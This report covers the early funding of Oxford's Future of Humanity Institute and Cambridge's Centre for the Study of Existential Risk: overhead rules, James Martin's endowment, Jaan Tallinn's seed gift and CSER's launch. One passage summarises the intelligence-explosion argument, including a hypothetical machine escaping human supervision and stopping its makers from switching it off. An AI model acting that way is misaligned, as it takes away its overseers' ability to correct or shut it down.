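# How Early Institutes for the Study of AI's Future Were Funded: Jaan Tallinn, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust

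## Who pays for a new university institute, and on what terms

Between 2005 and 2016, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge set up a handful of institutes to study, among other things, how artificial intelligence might affect humanity in the long run. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012; an existential risk is, roughly, one that threatens human extinction or something about as bad. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge leads with partners at other universities, opened in 2016. Most of the money to start these institutes came from people who had grown rich in technology and from charitable foundations. Three donors stand out at Cambridge: Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor; the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity;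 and the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), based in the Bahamas.

### Why universities seldom pay for a new subject themselves

British universities lose money on research. In 2024-25, those in England and Northern Ireland recovered 66.6% of their research costs, leaving a deficit of almost £5.49 billion, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), as reported in Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again*. The recovery rate was notably higher in 2010-11, so the shortfall was proportionally smaller when the Cambridge centres were starting out.

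Universities make up the difference from tuition fees and commercial income, according to UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public funder of research). That tends to favour subjects that already have students, because a new field has no degree course and so brings in no fees. A department that gives a new field a permanent post must usually give up a post in something it already teaches. A university may well offer rooms, administration and some of its existing professors' time, but it is much less likely to offer five new salaries.

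So the new posts depend on soft money, meaning temporary outside funding rather than the university's permanent budget. Researchers' contracts typically end with the grant, and the institute's director has to look for the next grant well before the current one runs out.

Some funders soften this by sharing the cost with the host. Leverhulme's Early Career Fellowships pay half the salary for a three-year post and leave the other half to the university. Funders can also offer a buyout, which pays an employer to free part of a researcher's time. The Royal Society (2014) described a Leverhulme-funded fellowship scheme in which the employer receives the full salary cost of a replacement teacher and the scientist gets a period of full-time research. A buyout lets an established professor work on a new subject without the need to create a permanent post in it.

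### Overheads and the full cost of a grant

A grant that pays a researcher's whole salary still leaves the university with overheads, such as the cost of an office, a library, and people to run the payroll and accounts. Many charities won't pay for these. The Healthcare Infection Society, a small medical charity, follows the usual division. It pays for staff, travel, equipment and consumables, and expects the host to cover the premises, the finance and personnel offices, and staff who divide their time among several projects.

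Full economic costing is the British method of pricing research to include overheads and academics' time. The University of Reading has applied for grants on this basis since September 2005 (*Introduction to full economic costing*). The state's research councils pay 80% of the full cost, and the host must agree to cover the rest from other resources (UKRI, *Costs you can apply for*). Charities generally follow their own rules.

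For example, a centre might want to employ one researcher for three years. Salary, pension and employer's taxes come to £180,000, and travel and workshops to £20,000, so the direct costs are £200,000. The university adds £150,000 for the office, the library and the central staff, which brings the full economic cost to £350,000. The funder's rule determines how much of this the university must pay.

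| Funder's rule | Funder pays | Host must find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs only | £200,000 | £150,000 |
| Direct costs, plus overheads up to 15% of the grant | about £235,000 | about £115,000 |
| 80% of full economic cost | £280,000 | £70,000 |

In this example, a grant that pays only direct costs covers 57% of the total. Actual recovery rates are similar. UKRI (2023) found that universities recovered 57% of the full cost of research for UK charities in each of the three years from 2019/20 to 2021/22, compared with 69% to 72% for the research councils.

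Even the councils' share falls short of the promised 80%. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2025) lists, among other reasons, inflation above the rate the funder fixed at the start, applicants who cut staff time to fit under a budget limit, and hosts that contribute their own money to make a bid look more competitive. *As cross-subsidisation falters, the UK must rethink research funding*, in Times Higher Education, also points out that a funder may give a project more time without more money, but somebody still has to pay the salaries and overheads in the meantime.

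In England, a public subsidy called the Charity Research Support Fund covers part of the overheads that charities leave unpaid on the research they fund, and the other parts of the UK have similar schemes. Because the subsidy is only partial, the university must pay the remaining overheads when a donor pays only direct costs. A university that accepts a large grant on those terms must be willing to lose money on it.

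### Gifts, grants, competitions and intermediaries

An unrestricted gift is probably the most useful money for an institute that does not yet exist. The recipient may spend it on any of its purposes without an agreed project, including overheads or an administrator, which few research grants would allow. The gift has no set end date, and when the money runs out the donor decides whether to give again. The donor's influence lies mainly in that decision and in the original choice of recipient. Gifts of this kind make good seed funding, the first and usually small sum that lets an institute exist long enough to seek larger grants. They can pay for the months spent writing applications, which the grants themselves do not cover. Tallinn's money for CSER was seed funding.

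A project grant pays for a described piece of work, with a budget, start and end dates, and reports. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) largely works this way. Its *Explore the projects we've funded* lists hundreds of awards, including a $233,785 grant to the London School of Economics, begun in 2020, for a theory of intelligence in cephalopods, the group that includes the octopus. The applicant proposes a subject within the funder's priorities, and the subject is more or less fixed once both sides have signed the agreement.

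Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Grantee Resources* shows how fixed the terms of a grant are. A grantee needs approval to move the end date, drop a promised output, replace the project director, raise spending on travel or overheads, or shift money between budget headings beyond a set margin. The contract is with the institution, so if the director takes a job elsewhere, the grant either stays with the institution or ends. If it ends, the old employer returns the unspent money and the new one submits a new proposal.

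The foundation's current rules on money are also strict, though those of 2015 may have differed. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *General Compliance*, overheads should generally not exceed 15% of a project's budget (the middle row of the table above), and grants should generally not run beyond 36 months. A renewal of more than $262,871 needs a robust plan for at least half of the money to come from elsewhere, and money from the two other foundations that Sir John Templeton created does not count towards that half.

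In responsive mode, applicants choose the subject and the funder chooses among their applications, usually awarding project grants. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024) describes this as the Trust's method, though the Trust does not fund medicine because other funders already spend heavily there. Academic reviewers assess the proposals. The Trust received 3,858 applications in 2024 and made 661 grants, or about one for every six applications.

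A funder that leaves the subject open can still favour some kinds of work through its criteria. Leverhulme particularly welcomes work that takes appropriate risks and crosses disciplines, which ought to help a subject that has no department of its own. Its ordinary project grants, of up to £500,000 over as much as five years, cover research salaries and associated costs, while universities rely on state subsidy for a contribution to overheads. Holders of multi-year grants report annually, and all holders report at the end. Grant holders cannot presume renewal, and those who want further funding must compete again with everyone else. Leverhulme's research centres can receive up to £10 million over ten years, so they can go much longer than most grant holders before reapplying.

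In re-granting, a donor sets a broad cause and gives money to an intermediary, which selects the final recipients. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) describes such an arrangement in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* Tallinn was giving him $200,000, through a programme of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to pass on to charitable organisations as he saw fit, though ideally his choices would relate to the survival and flourishing of civilisation. The intermediary's rules determine who covers the overheads, and some of the money may go towards running the intermediary.

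When a grant made through an intermediary ends, the recipient depends on two decisions, the intermediary's and its donor's. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that had distributed some of Tallinn's money, once told applicants that he would go on sponsoring grants through other bodies. A reader commented under BERI's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund now seemed to be running some of his grants to organisations. Tallinn was still funding the field, but an organisation that had learned what one intermediary wanted now had to approach another.

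### The three main donors

Jaan Tallinn is the least formal of the three funders because he gives as a private individual, with no trustees to persuade and no obligation to publish accounts. He was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. The Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Jaan Tallinn* also lists him as a co-founder of both CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that makes its own grants, and as a former investor director of the AI company DeepMind. He has therefore co-founded organisations that he funds and invested in the technology they study. Well after his first gift to Cambridge, he chose to be more open about his giving than he had to be. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page setting out his giving policies and a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he has since published yearly overviews.

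The Leverhulme Trust's wealth comes from Lever Brothers, the soap company that William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, made a household name with products such as Sunlight Soap, according to the *History of the Trust* published by a sister charity, the Leverhulme Trade Charities Trust. When Lever died in 1925, he left some of his shares in trust, partly for certain trade charities and partly for scholarships for research and education. These became Unilever shares when Lever Brothers became part of Unilever in 1930. Unilever is now paying for independent research into Lever's later business operations in the Congo and the Solomon Islands, and the Leverhulme Trade Charities Trust has promised to engage with it. A High Court declaration of 1983 separated the trade charities from research and education, and the Leverhulme Trust, a registered British charity, has since dealt only with the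 latter.

At the end of 2024 the Leverhulme Trust held investments of £4.33 billion, of which £2.13 billion was still in Unilever. All of its income that year, £103.7 million, came from investments, so it has no donors to satisfy, although a long slump in Unilever's shares would hurt its finances. It awarded £120.3 million in grants in 2024, while the Charity Commission lists its total expenditure as slightly lower, at £117.9 million. The trustees plan to spend an average of £120 million a year over the next five years, plus £100 million to mark the centenary.

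TWCF appears to be a Bahamian corporation, not a British trust. Its *Terms of Use* gives a legal name ending in "Inc.", an address in Nassau and Bahamian governing law, though a website's terms are weaker proof than an entry in an official register. Its founder, Sir John Templeton, was born in Tennessee in 1912 and made his money from international investment funds. He moved to Nassau in the late 1960s and became a naturalised British citizen there, according to TWCF's *Sir John Templeton*, which may be one reason for confusion about the foundation's status. He also founded two other charitable bodies with similar names, the Templeton Religion Trust and the John Templeton Foundation, which is based in Pennsylvania. Templeton wanted to use the tools of science to investigate what he called "new spiritual information", meaning progress in understanding human nature and the deepest realities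 of the physical world, so his foundation came to AI with interests of its own.

### What the institutes meant by existential risk

Around 2012 the institutes used "existential risk" in roughly the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's founding director, had given it ten years earlier: a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Researchers in the field worried less about asteroids and volcanoes, which humanity has survived for a very long time, than about dangers of its own making, such as engineered organisms, nuclear war and AI. By the long-term future of AI they meant the prospect of machines that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and the question of whose purposes such machines would serve.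 The programs of 2012 could transcribe speech or play a particular game well, but they interested these researchers mainly as early steps. Nobody could say when, or whether, the more capable machines would arrive. No experiment was likely to settle such questions within a 36-month grant, and probably few peer reviewers had worked on them, so it is not surprising that the first money came from individuals who were already worried.

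## James Martin's gift to Oxford and Jaan Tallinn's turn to AI risk, 2005 to 2011

James Martin was one such person, though he worried about much more than AI. He studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and became rich as an author and consultant on computing. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* credits him with more than 100 textbooks and a 1978 book, *The Wired Society*, that predicted much of how computers and telecommunications would change daily life. He thought specialists were losing the ability to think about the largest questions, and he wanted a university to pay people to do so.

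### The endowment

In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford £60 million, or $100 million, to create an interdisciplinary research school, according to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005). It was the largest gift the university had ever received. Later accounts give higher sums in pounds. *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure* (Newman, 2010) converts the $100 million to £66 million, and the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* puts the gift at more than £70 million. Exchange rates probably explain most of the difference. The safest figure to use is $100 million, which is also the one given by the Oxford Martin School, originally called the James Martin 21st Century School.

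A university invests an endowment and spends the yield. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, published by the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, described the gift as £3 million a year indefinitely, which is consistent with a 5% yield on £60 million. The annual figure mattered more to anyone hoping to start an institute, because it was roughly what the School could hand out each year.

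Times Higher Education (2005) reported that the School would have a permanent core of a director and a small administrative staff, with research groups around it that could change over time. Researchers in the new institutes would therefore still depend on temporary funding, even though it came from a permanent endowment inside their own university.

### How Bostrom's institute won a place

In 2005 Nick Bostrom was nearing the end of a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He had already met Martin, who put him in a documentary. According to Ough, Bostrom learned of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in using technology to enhance human abilities, and made his case to the university's fundraising office.

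FHI's staff used to tell a more colourful story, in which Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors and Martin was captivated. Ough (2025) gives reasons for caution in *The Misfit Prodigy*. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and insists there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so the story rests on second-hand memory. Neither version involves an open competition or outside reviewers, and Bostrom's proposal might well have struggled with either.

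Martin had formally left the choice of institutes to Oxford, but Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Martin advocated for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns readers that his history is not unbiased. Gratitude may colour what he writes about Martin. Still, the School's managers probably knew which of their institutes Martin liked.

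The proposal was very broad. On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It would study how technology might change human beings and look for places where a moderate investment could do a lot of good.

### What FHI received, and for how long

The first grant was enough to support a few people for three years. Sandberg gives the sums FHI received in its first decade, some of them after 2011.

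| Source | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and its extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, alongside that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

The £1.3 million averages a little over £200,000 a year over six years, or about 7% of the School's expected annual £3 million. By 2014, FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 and 12 staff, according to notes published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014).

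Sandberg estimates that the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and Amlin and private donors 20% each. Those shares match the table, but they appear to leave out research grants, including the European Union money that paid for FHI's first major project, so Martin's share was probably somewhat lower. Even so, only Martin's money kept FHI running in its early years, because the other funding was tied to specific work or came in small amounts.

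Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, but the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The earlier date most likely refers to FHI's core grant and the later one to the programme on future technology. This was formally a separate programme within the School, though Sandberg counts its money as FHI's. Bostrom's *CV* lists him as the programme's director from 2011 to 2014, which leaves the gap between 2014 and 2015 unexplained.

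Oxford had set FHI up for three years, so somebody must have agreed around 2008 to extend the first grant, but the School does not seem to have published its reasons. In its first twenty months or so, FHI had produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. The School's director, Ian Goldin, wanted research to be relevant to policy, and expected institutes to answer what Sandberg calls the "so what?" question about how their work could change the world. It is reasonable to guess that FHI's publications, its conferences and Martin's goodwill all counted in its favour, but there is no way to tell how much each one mattered.

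### The matched-funding challenge of 2009

In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered Oxford another $50 million, this time on condition that other donors gave the same amount within a year. The School met the target with gifts from 30 donors, including companies, charities and research bodies. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, named the financier George Soros as one of the donors.

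A researcher who wanted some of this money had to find an outside donor and then persuade the School to match the gift. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) reported more than 35 applications, from which the School selected 19 projects. These projects shared $100 million, an average of over $5 million each, which was far more than FHI had received in its first years. They included work on solar cells, vaccine design, the future of cities and climate change modelling.

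Matching stretches a donor's money, but it also gives other donors part of the decision. Martin's $50 million could go only to subjects for which someone else would pay half. That suits a university's established strengths much better than a new subject, since a professor of vaccine research probably already knows some foundations and companies that care about vaccines. FHI had only a few private supporters by then. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, drawing on FHI's own reports, mentions the Bright Horizons Foundation and three unnamed philanthropists in 2008-09, and about ten private gifts between 2008 and 2010.

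FHI already belonged to the School, and the 2010 newsletter lists it among the existing institutes, so its place there did not depend on the challenge. In 2011 FHI obtained its second large sum from the School, £1.2 million. The private donor gave £225,000, less than a fifth of that amount, so the School apparently did not require outside donations to match its own funding pound for pound.

### What a small grant did to the research

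Although FHI was free in principle to choose its questions, a grant of this size often left it unable to do so. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg writes that staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. The European project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and concerned the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's researchers tried to meet its requirements while keeping some time for the questions they cared about more. The university's normal procedures also limited FHI. Its appointment panels included faculty from outside the institute, so candidates had to make sense to conventional academics.

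This helps to explain why AI became a main subject of the institute only several years after it opened. FHI's members had long discussed the danger of AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the subject, spoke at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. It hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next to work on the technical side of AI safety.

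There is no sign that Martin or the School asked for this change. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quotes Goldin describing the School as an early supporter of research into AI's long-term effects. That is fair, although the School had mainly supported a group of people who were free to change their minds about what mattered most.

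More unrestricted money would probably have moved the institute's work further toward AI risk. *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, collected answers from FHI's staff. FHI then had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before, but Armstrong and Sandberg were both being paid from unassigned funds until the institute could find grants to cover them. One staff member said that extra money would let FHI hire more people, offer longer contracts and spend less time on applications, and would probably lead to a greater focus on AI risk. Staff who wanted donations had a reason to say this to readers who cared about AI risk, but it fits what FHI later did.

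### How Tallinn came to the argument

A blog supported by FHI mattered a good deal for the field's later funding. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, started the group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. Its early contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager and taught himself. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn read Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias around 2009.

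Tallinn had recently finished his work on Skype, which he said in a talk at about this time was probably the most successful project of his life. He was looking for something else to do, and Yudkowsky's posts led him to take up AI risk.

The argument that persuaded Tallinn concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. Because designing intelligent machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work in general would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better successor, which could design a better one still. If each round took less time than the last, the process might escape human supervision within months or even days. Greater capability would not guarantee that the machine's goals were good for people,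 and a machine far more capable than its makers might be able to stop them from switching it off.

Tallinn tested this argument much as he would have tested code. He has said that programmers get an intuitive sense of what it means for a thought to be fully specified. He could therefore ask whether an argument worked only because a metaphor had blurred two different things together, or whether each step was precise enough that a machine could in principle follow it. If he couldn't find a flaw, he gave the argument some probability. He took little notice of the credentials of whoever had made it, which helped the Singularity Institute, whose staff he has cheerfully called weird.

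This is a good way to catch bad reasoning, but less good for establishing whether the premises are true. Someone could accept every step above and still doubt that each round of improvement would be quicker than the last. Perhaps the easy improvements come first, or perhaps progress depends on slow things such as building chips and running experiments. The comparison with programming is also imperfect, because nobody in 2009 could test Yudkowsky's argument by running it. Tallinn has said that programming taught him humility, because a programmer who is sure that the code is right runs it and finds that it isn't. A careful reader of the argument might miss an error that only the event itself would reveal.

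Tallinn seems to have understood at least part of this. In 2018 he still regarded runaway self-improvement as one plausible route to disaster, but he had come to give weight to others. In one, AI systems reach or pass the human level without understanding their own workings well enough to improve themselves. People would then no longer be the best planners on the planet, which could be dangerous enough even without a sudden leap in a laboratory. He admitted that he missed having a single crisp idea of what might go wrong.

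### What Tallinn gave before 2012

Tallinn's gifts in these years are much harder to establish than Martin's, because the yearly overviews of his giving belong to a later period. In 2018 he said that he had supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over roughly the previous decade, but he did not break this down by year or recipient. He also said that he had begun to scale up his giving only in 2017, which suggests that his early gifts were small compared with his later ones. He would start newcomers with a little seed money and give more if they did well.

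The Singularity Institute was the obvious place for Tallinn to start giving, since its people had made the argument about AI risk that convinced him. This report has no reliable total for his gifts to it before 2012.

Anything Tallinn gave FHI directly before 2012 was part of the £760,000 it received from private individuals before 2016, or £985,000 if the separate £225,000 is added. That total covers every private donor over a decade, so it is only an upper limit on his gifts. FHI's reports for 2008 to 2010 left most of its private donors unnamed, so it is unclear whether Tallinn was one of them. He was certainly in touch with the institute. Ough describes him as an occasional visitor to its cramped offices, and repeats a joke attributed to him that the lack of windows would make FHI easier to simulate on a future computer.

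His reputation may have been worth more than his early donations. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has said that when he entered the field he asked what he could contribute, and realised that his programming career had left him with a brand. He could attach it to arguments that he believed but that other people would not take seriously from their original authors, who included a self-taught blogger.

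### Two kinds of patron

Martin started with a list of the century's problems and paid for a school to work on them. FHI shared the School with researchers on ageing, migration, stem cells and tropical forests. Martin funded so many subjects that it hardly mattered to the School whether any one institute had picked the right one. But no institute could count on much money. FHI got about a fifteenth of the School's yearly income and had to raise the rest of its budget elsewhere, for a while by writing about human enhancement.

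Tallinn started with a single argument and looked for people who understood it. That let him support an organisation such as the Singularity Institute, which had no professors, no faculty to vouch for it and little chance of passing an academic appointment panel. It also made his giving depend much more on his own judgement. If he missed a flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning, there was no committee to catch it before he gave money. He regularly backed several groups with different views, which gave him some protection, though he chose the groups himself.

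Martin's endowment and the School both outlived him, but FHI's share of the income ended within about a year or two of his death. The School had dozens of other programmes and no special reason to keep paying for FHI's subject. Tallinn cared about that subject in particular, but his gifts had no institution behind them at this stage and could stop whenever he lost interest.

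## Tallinn's seed gift and the start of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 to 2014

In September 2011 Tallinn, a Skype engineer, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher he had met at a conference, who was moving from Sydney to Cambridge. Price asked what he was working on. Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) told the story sixteen months later in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the New York Times. By then the two men were trying to set up a research centre.

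Price was about to become Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and he already knew Martin Rees a little through the philosophy of cosmology. Rees, the Astronomer Royal and then Master of Trinity College, had worried about dangerous technology for years. In a 2003 book he put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as one in two. Price thought he could help bring together Rees, Tallinn and their circles. He approached Rees soon after arriving in October, and in February 2012 Tallinn came to Cambridge to give a public lecture. That spring, Price said in the University of Cambridge's *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription* that the three were looking for funding and that he was pretty sure they would find it.

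### What Tallinn's reputation did

Tallinn likes to use Price as an example of how a reputation can influence people. In 2018 he said that Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times, but took them seriously only when someone known for being practical in software did.

Price's own account is milder. He already knew of the suggestion that AI might be dangerous and of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but Tallinn, a software engineer with his feet "so firmly on the ground", was the first person he had met who thought the problem so urgent. Price was intrigued, and impressed that Tallinn was trying to do something about it. Tallinn's reputation won him a serious hearing, but Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

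Tallinn was known mainly for Skype. Price's colleagues at Trinity queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. His own name meant much less to the public. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, still introduced him to Fortune readers as far more obscure than Elon Musk, though Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor.

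Price's argument differs from the one that had persuaded Tallinn. He starts from the limits on the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. Such constraints, along with a good deal of accident, shaped human intelligence, which gives us control over the planet. Technology will probably let us get around the constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities. Intelligence, which has stayed fixed throughout human history, will then begin to change. Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change in reasonable shape.

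He also answered several objections. To people who say that nobody knows what intelligence is, he replied that what matters is what it does. If machines might one day control the environment better than people do, he argued, there is cause for concern whether or not anyone calls them intelligent. A machine that made furniture could be dangerous if it took over resources people need to survive, even if it could not write philosophy. To people who think that machines will never match minds, he replied that the brain can be inspected, so its methods can be copied, at least in principle. He challenged doubters to say where in the evolution from fish to humans biology did something that no machine could ever do.

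This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machines could never surpass us, but it offers almost no evidence about how soon such machines might arrive. The step from "machines may surpass us" to "we should worry" also relies on a lack of reassurance, which is much weaker than evidence of harm. But Price only needed to show that the subject deserved some research, and the argument is probably good enough for that.

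Price's argument doesn't depend on the premise that each round of machine self-improvement would be quicker than the last. Scholars could therefore join the Cambridge project while rejecting the argument that had brought Tallinn into the field, and some were bound to do so. Rees wrote mostly about biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist whom Price had met worried most about designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. To include such people, the centre had to cover more than AI.

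### A launch without a centre

In April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, told LessWrong readers that the Cambridge centre would launch the following year. He thought its output would depend hugely on whom the founders picked to run it. By the end of June the founders were calling it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, working on a prospectus and welcoming offers of support, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). They had no staff yet, but they had eight advisers, including Bostrom, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk.

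In November 2012, the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together "to propose a new centre". Much of the press overlooked that the centre was only a proposal, and several headlines said Cambridge was opening a "Terminator" centre. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012), a LessWrong post, listed 16 stories from two days, by outlets that included the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and Fox News. Google News showed 119 sources. One reader found pictures from the Terminator films in eight of the 16 stories and references to the films in the text of eleven. Only New Scientist's story had neither a Terminator picture nor any reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

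Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at FHI with no official role at CSER, wrote in a comment under the list that the founders had run a deliberate media campaign and had finished it. As far as he knew, CSER did not yet exist in a practical sense, since it had no employees and the founders were still gathering seed funding.

The founders had reasons to launch the centre before it existed. A former president of the Royal Society and a founder of Skype could attract publicity without having published any research together. Price also said that if these risks were real, their resemblance to science fiction added to the danger by keeping them from being seriously investigated, and he wanted Cambridge to give them academic standing. Photographs of killer robots probably did little to help with that, but Ó hÉigeartaigh was pleased that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public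 at all.

Another reader was less cheerful, and recalled Robin Hanson's observation that prominent academics avoid risky subjects until they become fashionable, then take them over from the people who did the early work. FHI and the Singularity Institute had seldom had this kind of attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that if the result was less existential risk, he would be the first to raise a glass to the fashion. This was perhaps easy for him to say, since FHI intended to work with CSER. He later joined CSER himself.

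The publicity led people to ask what had become of the centre. About nine months after the launch, Ó hÉigeartaigh posted a progress report, partly to answer them.

### A host and a borrowed manager

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* gives more detail about Tallinn's money than anything else published at the time. In the summer of 2013, a generous donation from Tallinn was paying to set CSER up. By then it had a host within the university, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), which would provide logistical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh would be CSER's acting manager for the next six to twelve months, guided by Price, Rees and Tallinn.

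The donation covered a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for fundraising and writing grant applications. It also bought out part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. He kept his job at FHI, which used the money to hire part-time staff who would take over some of his work there and help with some of CSER's. CSER got a manager who already knew the subject, and he didn't have to leave a secure job for one that might last only six months. FHI gave up some of his time, but it considered establishing CSER to be of the highest priority. The arrangement lasted at least until April 2014, when Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2014) listed him as both FHI's senior academic manager and CSER's academic project manager.

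Before CRASSH took it in, CSER was little more than Price, Rees and Tallinn, who all had other jobs, and a list of advisers. A funder needs an institution that can sign an agreement, receive the money and employ the researchers, and somebody has to book rooms and keep accounts. CRASSH already did these things, so CSER didn't have to spend a small gift on building its own administration. CRASSH also had no degree course to staff, so it could presumably take CSER in more easily than a teaching department could.

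A humanities centre was a slightly strange home for work on engineered viruses, but it suited Price, and the early applications probably leaned towards the humanities as a result. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) wrote that CSER's first successful grants were heavy on philosophy and social science, partly because of CSER's leadership and early reputation. He expected CSER to move towards the sciences as it built up contacts there. The Centre for Science and Policy, which had organised Tallinn's lecture, offered help in reaching policymakers.

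One reader of the 2013 update complained that the organisers should give their own money or time, and that groups like this put more effort into competing for funds than into reducing risks. He added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done the most notable work without any visible funding, though Bostrom's work did have visible funding from the Oxford Martin School. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the founders were giving both money and time. Price and Rees were recruiting advisers, meeting funders and writing applications. Tallinn was making introductions, talking to the press and helping with the website, though Ó hÉigeartaigh was trying to keep that to a minimum because it was a poor use of Tallinn's time.

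The complaint is partly fair, because by 2013 CSER had published little or nothing and was spending its money on fundraising and events. But almost no other funder will pay for that work. Three years later, when CSER had several grants, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that most of them didn't allow it to hire people for project management, communications or administration. He said unrestricted money was always valuable because it let the centre hold a timely workshop, support a promising doctoral student, or put some of its own funds into a grant bid to improve the bid's chances.

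### How much Tallinn gave

The best available figure for the gift comes from the journalist Mara Hvistendahl, who wrote in Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) that Tallinn co-founded CSER in 2012 with an initial outlay of close to $200,000. She spent time with him and Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, so one of them may well have told her. But neither Tallinn nor the university seems to have published the sum or any gift agreement, so the figure depends on one reporter's account, written six years later.

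The date is also a little uncertain. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in late November 2012 that the founders were still gathering seed funding, and he first described the donation as in use in the summer of 2013. Tallinn may have promised the money in 2012 and paid it later, or Ó hÉigeartaigh, then an outsider, may not have heard about it. The words "initial outlay" suggest that more followed.

At 2012 exchange rates, $200,000 was about £125,000. That would not have paid for one postdoctoral researcher for three years, if salary, pension, tax and travel came to £200,000. It would have run FHI for about two months on its 2014 budget. Spread over the two years between the summer of 2013 and the arrival of CSER's first researchers, it was a little over £60,000 a year, which could plausibly have covered the uses Ó hÉigeartaigh described, part of a manager's time and some events. It was too small to fund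 a research programme, and nobody involved seems to have expected it to do so.

### The European bid

CSER's founders wanted academic funders to pay for the research. After the launch in November 2012, Price contacted FHI about applying for grants together. In January 2013 they sent a proposal titled "A New Science of Existential Risk" to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of academic research chosen by peer review. If the proposal succeeded, the grant would pay for an initial five-year research programme.

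The proposal's four lead investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and on what we owe to future generations. The proposal passed the first two rounds. When Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote his update, he was waiting for a final decision at the end of 2013 and hoped to hire a full research team the following spring.

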